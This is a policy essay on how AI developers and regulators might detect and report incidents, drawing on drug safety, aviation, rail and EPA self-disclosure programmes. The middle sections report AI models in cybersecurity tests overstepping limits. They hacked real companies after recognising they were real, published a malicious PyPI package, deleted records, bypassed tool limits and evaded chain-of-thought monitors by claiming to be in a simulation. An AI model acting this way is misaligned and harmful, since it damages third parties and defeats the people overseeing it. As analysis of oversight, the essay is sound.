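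Even so, a PRR of 5 does not mean that the drug causes liver failure, let alone that it makes it five times as likely. The database doesn't record the people who took the drug and stayed well, so nobody can calculate a risk from it. Doctors report only a fraction of the reactions they see, and they report more after a story in the news. Some patients may have taken the drug because their livers were already failing. Two people may have reported the same case.

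The ratio can change even when the number of liver failures doesn't. If doctors had not reported 190 of the other 380 reactions to the new drug, its PRR would have been 9.5. An older drug that accounts for many of the liver failure reports may also hide a real signal, because it raises the comparison rate. And in a database with thousands of drugs and thousands of reactions, some pairs will meet the criteria by chance.

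Regulators therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate further. They read the individual cases to see, for example, whether the patient recovered after stopping the drug. They may then check the health records of everyone who took it. AI developers have an advantage here because they can keep records of all the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

Complete records do not solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose a company has records of a million model runs, and the model did something dangerous in ten of them. The company's detector catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will find nine of the ten dangerous runs and flag about 10,000 harmless ones with them, so reviewers will have to read more than 1,100 flagged runs for each real case. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

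sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of runs that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous runs that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. In this example the answer is 0.09%.

A second detector of the same quality, applied only to the flagged runs, would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and keep about eight of the nine real cases. But this assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and both may well misclassify the same misleading passages.

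The same detector's alarms are far more reliable when the problem is common. If 10% of the runs were dangerous, about 91% of its alarms would be real. Reviewers who learned to dismiss alarms when dangerous runs were rare could therefore do a lot of damage by keeping that habit when such runs are common.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the automated checks Anthropic runs on its training environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses for reinforcement learning. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the resulting flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. The company suspects that such flaws, which can reward a model for cheating, contributed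 to the break-ins it discovered that summer.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later, on 23 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Evidence from the first day led it to stop all its cybersecurity evaluations. It identified three incidents on 24 July and published its findings on 30 July.

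All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such evaluations. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and began its own investigation. In each test, Claude had to break into fictional computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

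In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it recognised at some point that the system was real, but it carried on.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI required an email address, so Claude tried to find money for a phone number to open an email account, then found a provider that did not require a phone number. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security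 company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

A developer can't wait for victims to complain before looking for incidents like these. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but that had not alerted Anthropic.

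Anthropic already had the records. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally only run automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A company that checked a random 5% of its runs would have only about a one-in-four chance of picking any of the six that mattered here. Airlines avoid this problem by analysing every flight they can.

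### What the search missed

The July search gave only a minimum number of incidents. In September Anthropic reported a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to search the records, and they had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling records for METR's planned independent investigation.

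Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million, about 2%, with signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) argues that duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that Anthropic's search shows how much work it takes to find out. The first point matters because such duties could reward companies that don't look. But the article exaggerates the work needed to find these incidents. Anthropic found three of them within two days among 141,006 runs, and staff came across the other while collecting files. It needed to scan the 481 million transcripts to be reasonably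 confident that there were no more.

That confidence has limits, since Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the attack as doing no real harm. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

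Finding an event in the records also does not explain why it happened. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and it thought it had taken the model's statements too much at face value. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The September account also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.

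Anthropic can calculate a rate from its records, which drug regulators can't do from their reports. The rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But four of those six runs were repeats of the same test with the same unlucky name, and all six ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude would attack somebody in ordinary use.

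Developers can also look for smaller deviations, which are more like an airline's exceedances. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and found that they did minimal harm. Some involved websites of American government agencies, which Anthropic notified.

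Other organisations have begun to check their records. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

### Meta's disclosure

Anthropic had encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. On 5 August, six days after Anthropic published its review, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta was responding to the press after the news site The Information first reported the incident, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

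Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and Irregular said it was exactly the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal environment. A fault at a shared supplier can look like an isolated accident to each customer. American airlines can compare flight data with one another without revealing names, which makes such patterns easier to see. Anthropic and Meta had no comparable system for their evaluation records.

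Meta disclosed much less than Anthropic. Its statement gave the cause but not when the attack took place, how the company learned of it or how many other runs it had checked. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter asking for a timeline, and asking whether staff had monitored the tests live and whether any other Meta model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta was still investigating and planned to release more information afterwards. From what Meta had published by then, outsiders could not tell whether it had searched all its records and found only this incident, or had not yet searched for others.

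## Confidential reports from staff

A company's records may show that a model found a password in a text file, but not why somebody left it there. The engineer who left it could explain why and add that her whole team does the same, but she may fear that her employer will blame her. She can explain in a confidential report, whose recipient knows who sent it but keeps her name from employers and regulators.

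American aviation adopted confidential reporting after a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but airlines had no system for sharing such information with each other (NASA, 2021). About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

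### One report's path through NASA

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon gave NASA the job of receiving the reports, so that the regulator would never see the names of the people who filed them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in 1976.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. That evening she fills in a form on NASA's website and explains that she had slept only four hours. The top section of the form, called the identification strip, holds her name and contact details.

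Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. They first look for crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. They leave the names in both kinds of report. NASA tells people not to submit such reports.

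If the analysts see a danger that needs fixing, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it. NASA cannot order a repair. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

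NASA puts every report into a broad category but analyses only some in detail. An analyst may phone the pilot with questions, and combines the pilot's report with any others about the same event. NASA then deletes everything that could identify the pilot, returns the identification strip and destroys the original report. After that, the report is anonymous even to NASA. NASA adds the remaining record to a public database.

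The returned strip carries a time stamp, and the pilot may need it later. If the FAA learns of her mistake from another source, such as air traffic control, it can still investigate and find that she broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent;
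- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports, and it said in 2021 that NASA had never breached confidentiality. But the protection limits only what the FAA can do, so an airline that learns of a pilot's mistake from another source can still discipline the pilot.

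### Review by the company, the union and the regulator

NASA can warn an airport about its markings, but it can't retrain a pilot or change an airline's rosters. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) makes such changes possible by keeping reports somewhat less secret. Airlines and repair companies can choose to run a programme for their own staff. Each report goes to a review committee with one member from management, one from the union or another employee group, and one FAA inspector.

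The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) requires the committee to reach consensus, meaning every member can accept the decision even if it is not their first choice. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. Once the committee accepts it, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The company can't use the report to discipline her either, although it can act on information it got independently. She may have to complete extra training, and she loses her protection if she doesn't.

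The committee can also recommend changes to the company itself. The company may refuse, but the programme's manager must record the reason. Contractors' staff can take part only if their employer's contract provides for it. The same restriction could matter in AI, since a contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environments behind the Anthropic and Meta break-ins.

### Honest error and recklessness

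Neither programme protects staff from punishment for everything they report. In what safety specialists call a "just culture", an organisation does not punish honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for reckless or deliberate misconduct. Punishing every mistake would discourage staff from reporting, but if the organisation forgave everything, reckless employees could escape punishment by reporting themselves.

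ASAP excludes reports of reckless or intentional conduct, as well as reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood. The FAA defines reckless conduct as a gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. Conduct is intentional if the person knows that a rule forbids it. The committee may make an exception for a pilot who broke a rule because an emergency in flight required it.

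In the invented example, an engineer who forgot about the password in the text file made an honest mistake. If she had read a warning that models use stray passwords and left the password there to save time, she was arguably reckless. If she left it there knowing a rule forbade it, she acted intentionally. The file and the login are the same in all three cases, so someone has to judge what she knew and how much she cared.

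It matters who makes that judgement, because a manager who set an impossible deadline has a reason to blame the engineer. Under ASAP, an employee representative and an FAA inspector sit on the committee that decides, and a 2018 law requires the committee to presume that a report qualifies unless there are grounds to exclude it. Where no such programme exists, the employer usually decides alone.

### Why most railroads stayed out

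The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, tried to copy the aviation model. Its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) began as a pilot in 2007. Railroad workers report near misses to NASA, which removes the names and passes the reports to a team from the railroad, the union and the FRA. The team looks for causes and recommends remedies.

By August 2022, only 23 of the nearly 800 American railroads had joined the close call system, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. These 23 railroads covered about 23% of eligible workers and included none of the seven largest freight railroads.

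The auditors asked 14 railroads outside the system, including those seven, why they had not joined. Ten said they had similar systems of their own. Six were concerned about the limits on discipline, and some of these feared that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment. Five complained that the information arrived too slowly, and five doubted that the system was truly confidential. NASA normally holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the sender, so releasing information faster could weaken confidentiality. The sample was small and not representative, and some other railroads had barely heard of C3RS.

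Railroads that did join had trouble getting useful reports. One received a report that read only, "I was speeding." Another had received a single report in about three years. At one railroad, the review team spent most of its meetings arguing over whether workers qualified for protection in cases that managers already knew about, although such cases made up only 8 to 10% of reports.

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic gases. The largest freight railroads then promised to join C3RS. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* reported two and a half years later that none had fully done so. BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started limited trials, and Norfolk Southern's included about 1,000 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety*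 (2024). A working group on the remaining disagreements reached an impasse. *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder* describes a February 2026 bill that would require the largest railroads and Amtrak to take part for two years.

A railroad does not win its workers' trust just by joining C3RS. The FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) studied a trial at three sites of one large freight railroad and found that workers remained wary of the program's promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, and it planned for this trial to last only a year too. Amtrak had joined C3RS, but its unions temporarily withdrew during a contract dispute and the introduction of a "zero-tolerance" safety policy. In April 2016, during that withdrawal, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near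 Chester, Pennsylvania, and killed two workers. Investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions.

Some evidence suggests that the system prevents accidents. CBS News cites an FRA analysis in which accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railroads and 3% at the others. But the railroads chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been working harder on safety anyway.

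C3RS depends on employers' consent, a weakness that ASRS avoids. A pilot can report to NASA without anyone's permission because the main reward for reporting is a waiver of penalties by the FAA itself. A railroad worker also needs protection from his employer, which the employer must agree to give because the system is voluntary.

### What a count of reports measures

Hospitals have similar trouble getting staff to report. Wei and Heim reviewed research from medicine and other fields and found that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason people stay silent. Some people still feel this fear when the system is anonymous. It can also weaken an organisation's internal reporting if the law later requires the organisation to pass on names.

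Fear only partly explains why staff fail to report incidents. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought they should report the event. Clear instructions about what to report might therefore help as much as confidentiality.

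The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose one AI company has 100 near misses and its staff report 10% of them, while another has 40 and its staff report 50%. The first company receives 10 reports and the second receives 20. The second looks twice as dangerous, though it had fewer than half as many near misses. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count could lower it by making staff afraid to report.

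Reports to ASRS rose about 22-fold, from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. They fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

A count of reports is more useful when someone can estimate the share of events that people report. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. AI developers could make a similar estimate by comparing staff reports with computer records. If monitors recorded 50 incidents that staff saw at the time, and staff reported five of them, the company would know that its reporting system missed most of them. This comparison would not work for a hazard that leaves no record, such as a team's habit of skipping a safety check.

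### Protection for AI staff

AI engineers have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. Their employer can dismiss them or sue them over a confidentiality agreement, while a regulator has no licence to suspend. They may also stay silent to avoid losing money. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put shares worth nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

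In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about such agreements. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

*SB 53*, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues successfully under SB 53 can recover attorney's fees.

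Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation. The company must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any the reporter has accused. The National Law Review adds that employers must give all staff clear notice of their rights.

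The law leaves out many AI workers. Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. The engineer who noticed the stray login might not qualify if she normally builds programming tests, and the law appears to exclude contractors' staff. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

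The definition of danger is also narrow. Sayidali and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk under SB 53 must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A harmless login falls far short of that. The engineer could argue that the model's behavior might one day cause a catastrophe, but she would be taking a legal risk as well as risking her career.

Sayidali and colleagues favour a federal bill that would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. The bill's test for protection suits unregulated hazards much better than California's does.

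Some developers had published policies on staff reporting before California acted. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of that policy, and OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns the same month. Anthropic's promise covered breaches of its own commitments, so employees could not be sure they could use the channel to report a danger that the policy did not mention.

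A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge these cases from outside. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three fired researchers had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. They said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

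*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) takes the researchers' side. One of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside group investigating the Hugging Face breach. Another, Jasmine Wang, said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch and the two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. OpenAI has not published its evidence.

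Whoever is right, OpenAI both made the accusation and ruled on it. Under an arrangement like ASAP, an employee representative and a government inspector would also have a say in whether a safety report deserved protection. If Wang's account is accurate, she promptly reported an honest mistake, as aviation's programmes encourage people to do. Her dismissal could discourage others from reporting their own mistakes, even if OpenAI had other reasons for it.

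### An aviation-style system for AI

Technology researcher Kris Shrishak and others have proposed a voluntary reporting system for AI modelled on aviation's. Wei and Heim say ASRS found safety information that was unavailable elsewhere. The faulty tests from Irregular gave AI developers a problem much like the one in 1974. An engineer who noticed the fault early could have warned every developer through a body like NASA without revealing her name.

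Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily, because AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, the industry has almost no unions, and AI can cause harm in many sectors at once. They also warn that close cooperation could lead a regulator to serve the industry it oversees.

These obstacles are not equally serious. The spread across sectors matters much less for events inside a few frontier developers than for harm after release, which a hospital or a bank may be the first to notice. The lack of unions is a loss, because unions helped to run several of aviation's programmes, but ASAP's rules already allow an employee group to take a union's place.

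Rivalry between companies is less of a problem if individual workers can report without their employer's consent than if companies have to volunteer, as the railroads did. AI staff would then need more protection than ASRS offers, since a waiver of government penalties is of little use to someone who fears being fired. A law could forbid employers from punishing workers for such reports, whatever their contracts said, and could also cover contractors' staff.

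The industry's small size is harder to overcome, because it makes reporters easier to identify. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, so one pilot's account is easy to hide among them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of strange new behaviour might narrow its source to a team of ten people. One small railroad gave a similar reason for staying out of C3RS. To protect reporters, the recipient could wait until several companies had reported the same behaviour before warning anyone, but the warning might then come too late.

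## Disclosing one's own breach of a rule

A company that discovers it has broken a rule may prefer to fix the problem quietly to avoid a fine. Under a self-disclosure programme, the authority reduces or waives the penalty if the company finds the breach, reports it promptly and corrects it. In return, the authority learns of breaches that its own inspectors might never have found.

### The EPA's discount

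The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its audit policy in 1995. The revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" part takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the "gravity-based" part punishes the company.

Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by installing a filter a year late. If inspectors caught it, the EPA might add a gravity-based penalty of $400,000, for a total of $500,000. The agency waives the $400,000 if the factory meets nine conditions:

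- it found the breach through an audit or a system for checking compliance;
- the law did not require the monitoring that revealed the breach;
- it told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovering the breach;
- it did so before the government, a citizens' group or a whistleblower exposed the breach or was about to;
- it corrected the breach, usually within 60 days, and repaired any harm;
- it agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence;
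- it had not committed a closely related breach at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across several sites in the past five;
- the breach caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not violate an existing order or settlement;
- it cooperated with the EPA.

A factory that found the breach by chance, but met the other eight conditions, would get 75% off the gravity-based penalty and pay $200,000 in all. In either case the EPA can still collect the $100,000. Otherwise companies could profit by complying late and gain an unfair advantage over competitors that bought their filters on time.

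The EPA also generally agrees not to recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the conditions, although it may still recommend prosecuting individual employees. The Department of Justice makes the final decision.

The 21 days begin when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may have occurred, so managers can't delay the deadline by ignoring an engineer's message. A company that isn't sure whether it broke a rule should disclose anyway and let the EPA decide. If a similar policy had covered OpenAI in May 2026, and a rule had forbidden what its agents were doing, the 21 days would have begun the day an internal team saw the message board, even though the company's leaders didn't know.

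The EPA's condition about required monitoring could discourage self-reporting in AI. Under that condition, a factory gets no discount for a breach that a legally required smokestack monitor detects. If a law made developers monitor every training run, a discount on the same terms would not cover the breaches that the monitors found. Lawmakers would have to drop the condition or accept that companies had less reason to report those breaches.

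The EPA publishes the settlements it reaches under the policy. It opposes state laws that keep companies' environmental audits secret, because people living near a factory may need to know what it released and why. But it promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations, since companies might then stop writing them.

Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, according to an agency statement quoted in EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA’s Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

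### Twenty-four hours to tell the FAA

Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), an airline must notify the agency within 24 hours of detecting an apparent violation, and normally before the agency learns of it some other way.

If an airline discovers on Monday morning that three of its planes have flown after a required inspection was due, it must stop flying them at once and notify its FAA inspector by Tuesday morning. The FAA will accept the disclosure only if the violation was neither reckless nor intentional and doesn't raise doubts about whether the airline is qualified to operate. A more senior FAA official reviews the inspector's decision to accept.

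The airline then has ten business days to send a written report, or 30 calendar days if it needs longer to work out a remedy. The report must identify the root causes and propose a "comprehensive fix", with dates and the name of the person responsible. If the maintenance software had lost track of planes bought from another airline, the airline would have to correct the software and look for other planes with the same problem, as well as inspecting these three.

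The FAA reviews the plan and monitors the work. At the end, the airline audits itself to check that the remedy worked, and the inspector closes the case without a penalty.

Disclosure is still a risk for the airline. If the FAA rejects the report for any reason except that no violation occurred, or if the airline fails to carry out the remedy, the agency can investigate and use the whole report as evidence. An airline that is unsure whether it broke a rule therefore risks little by reporting, but one that behaved recklessly may be giving the FAA evidence against it.

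Unlike the EPA's settlements, the airlines' disclosures are protected from public release. That probably makes airlines more willing to report their own violations, but it also means passengers can't see what their airline has admitted.

The two agencies also differ when an employee reports a violation before the company does. The EPA denies the company its discount if a whistleblower has already told the government. The FAA may still accept a company's disclosure after learning of the violation through ASAP, the programme in which employees' reports go to a joint committee. An airline therefore has less reason to resent an employee who reports promptly.

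### When disclosure is cheaper than silence

How large should the discount be? Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out an answer using a simple economic model. Someone who has broken a rule can report it and pay a fine of r, or stay silent and risk a larger fine of s. If the probability of detection is p, the expected fine for silence is p × s. A person who cares only about the expected cost will report if

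r ≤ ps

Suppose the full fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A company that stays silent faces an expected fine of 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000. If the authority charges $199,000 to companies that report themselves, reporting is slightly cheaper on average.

A discount of about 80% for confessing leaves the deterrent almost unchanged, because a company deciding whether to break the rule would expect to pay about $200,000 with or without the discount. The authority also saves money because it doesn't have to inspect companies that have already confessed.

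Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 companies, 100 of which have broken a rule. If it inspects 20% of the companies at $10,000 each, it carries out 200 inspections and spends $2 million. If the 100 offenders report themselves, the authority can inspect 20% of the other 900. That takes 180 inspections and saves $200,000, although processing the reports would use up some of that. Offenders that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of facing a 20% chance of a fine five times as large.

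The authority still has to inspect. If the chance of detection fell to 5%, the expected fine for silence would be $50,000, far less than the $199,000 a company would pay to confess. The EPA may be about to test this. Geis and Patel (2026), in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*, describe a memo of December 2025 that shifted the agency towards less formal enforcement. ArentFox Schiff's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, a law firm's advice to companies, gives two reasons to keep carrying out audits when the agency is bringing fewer cases, neither of which depends on fear of the EPA: prompt compliance is part of good governance, and disclosure can reduce the risk of enforcement by the states.

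Kaplow and Shavell also argue that the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small when they already have a lot. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both broken a rule in the incidents they disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic would therefore have had the better claim to a discount. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI's part in the breach would probably have come out anyway, whereas Anthropic told at least two organisations about break-ins they had not noticed.

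In the model everyone confesses, but in practice not everyone does. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that real discounts are often too small, that some people underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that others know their own breach would be unusually hard to detect. A frontier developer may well be in this last position, since it holds nearly all the records of what its unreleased models have done.

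### When there is no fine to reduce

No rule covers an unregulated hazard, so the fine for keeping quiet about it is zero:

ps = 0.2 × $0 = $0

The authority can't offer a discount, because it can't charge less than zero. Disclosure still has drawbacks, such as legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers, and in this model any such drawback favours silence.

Companies do sometimes disclose unregulated hazards, partly because they may suffer more if someone else reveals them first. Kaplow and Shavell's model can take this into account. Let k be the cost of disclosing, and L the damage to the company's business if outsiders discover that it kept the hazard secret. With no fine on either side, disclosure is cheaper when

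k < pL

If disclosure would cost a company $5 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, disclosing saves it money on average only if exposure would cost more than $25 million. At a 1% chance of discovery, exposure would have to cost more than $500 million. Fear of exposure is therefore the weakest incentive to disclose when outsiders are least likely to find the hazard themselves and so most need to be told about it.

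Some companies will disclose anyway, because they want to warn others or believe it is right. To get more companies to disclose, a government can't use the EPA's method, but it could make disclosure less risky, for example by keeping reports confidential or promising not to use them for enforcement, as the FAA does with flight data. It could also require certain reports and fine companies that don't file them.

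### Why companies may avoid looking

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company knows what it has done, but in practice it may have to spend a lot of money to find out. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) mentions that Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at its four Texas facilities.

A company may also have reasons not to find out whether it is breaking a rule. A factory manager who suspects that a smokestack's pollution filter is faulty could test it. But the test would create records that a court could order the company to produce, and witnesses who might call the regulator. If the EPA is unlikely to notice the fault on its own, the manager may prefer not to know, even if the repair would be cheap.

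The brewer Coors carried out a costly audit in Colorado and found that beer spilled during production was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines, although officials would never have known about the violation without the company's audit.

This problem calls for a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's formula suggests. Suppose a breach carries a fine of $1 million and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering it if the company never investigates. The expected fine is $50,000. If the company does investigate, it creates records and witnesses that raise the chance of discovery to 20% and the expected fine to $200,000. A fine of $199,000 for self-reporting would persuade a company that already knew about the breach to confess, but a company that didn't yet know would do better not to investigate. To make investigating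 worthwhile, the authority would have to charge self-reporters less than $50,000, and even less if the investigation was expensive.

That is a good argument for the EPA's decision to waive the whole gravity-based penalty for companies that look for breaches systematically. Based on an earlier model, published in 2000, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed lowering fines to the extent that a company's own audits help regulators detect breaches.

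However, the EPA's policy seems to have drawn out mostly minor breaches. Pfaff and colleagues compared cases from the policy's early years with those the EPA had found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17% of the others. In one case, the telephone company GTE had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which accounted for 511 of the 600 violations described in an EPA newsletter.

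A paperwork violation can be serious, since firefighters need to know if a building contains acid. The researchers therefore also compared the fines that the EPA proposed before any discount, and these too suggested that self-disclosed violations were less severe. Part of the difference may be due to the policy's conditions, because companies often discover illegal emissions through legally required monitoring, and such discoveries don't qualify. But one would also expect these results if companies disclosed small breaches and kept quiet about large ones. A high number of disclosures is therefore poor evidence that a programme is uncovering the worst problems.

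### Do companies that disclose behave better?

Self-disclosure would be more useful to regulators if it also showed which companies they could trust. Toffel and Short (2008) investigated this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, using facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's policy between 1997 and 2003, and thereby committed to regular internal audits.

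The researchers wanted to know whether these facilities kept that commitment. They couldn't observe the audits directly, so they looked at releases of toxic chemicals caused by accidents and other abnormal events. A company that regularly checks its tanks should have fewer leaks. They also counted government inspections to see whether regulators had begun to treat the facilities differently.

On average, facilities that disclosed went on to have fewer accidental releases, and regulators inspected them less. But the researchers found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities that already had good compliance records, not at those with worse records.

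*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version, found that facilities that disclosed their own breaches had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. It concluded that regulators had been justified in giving these facilities less attention.

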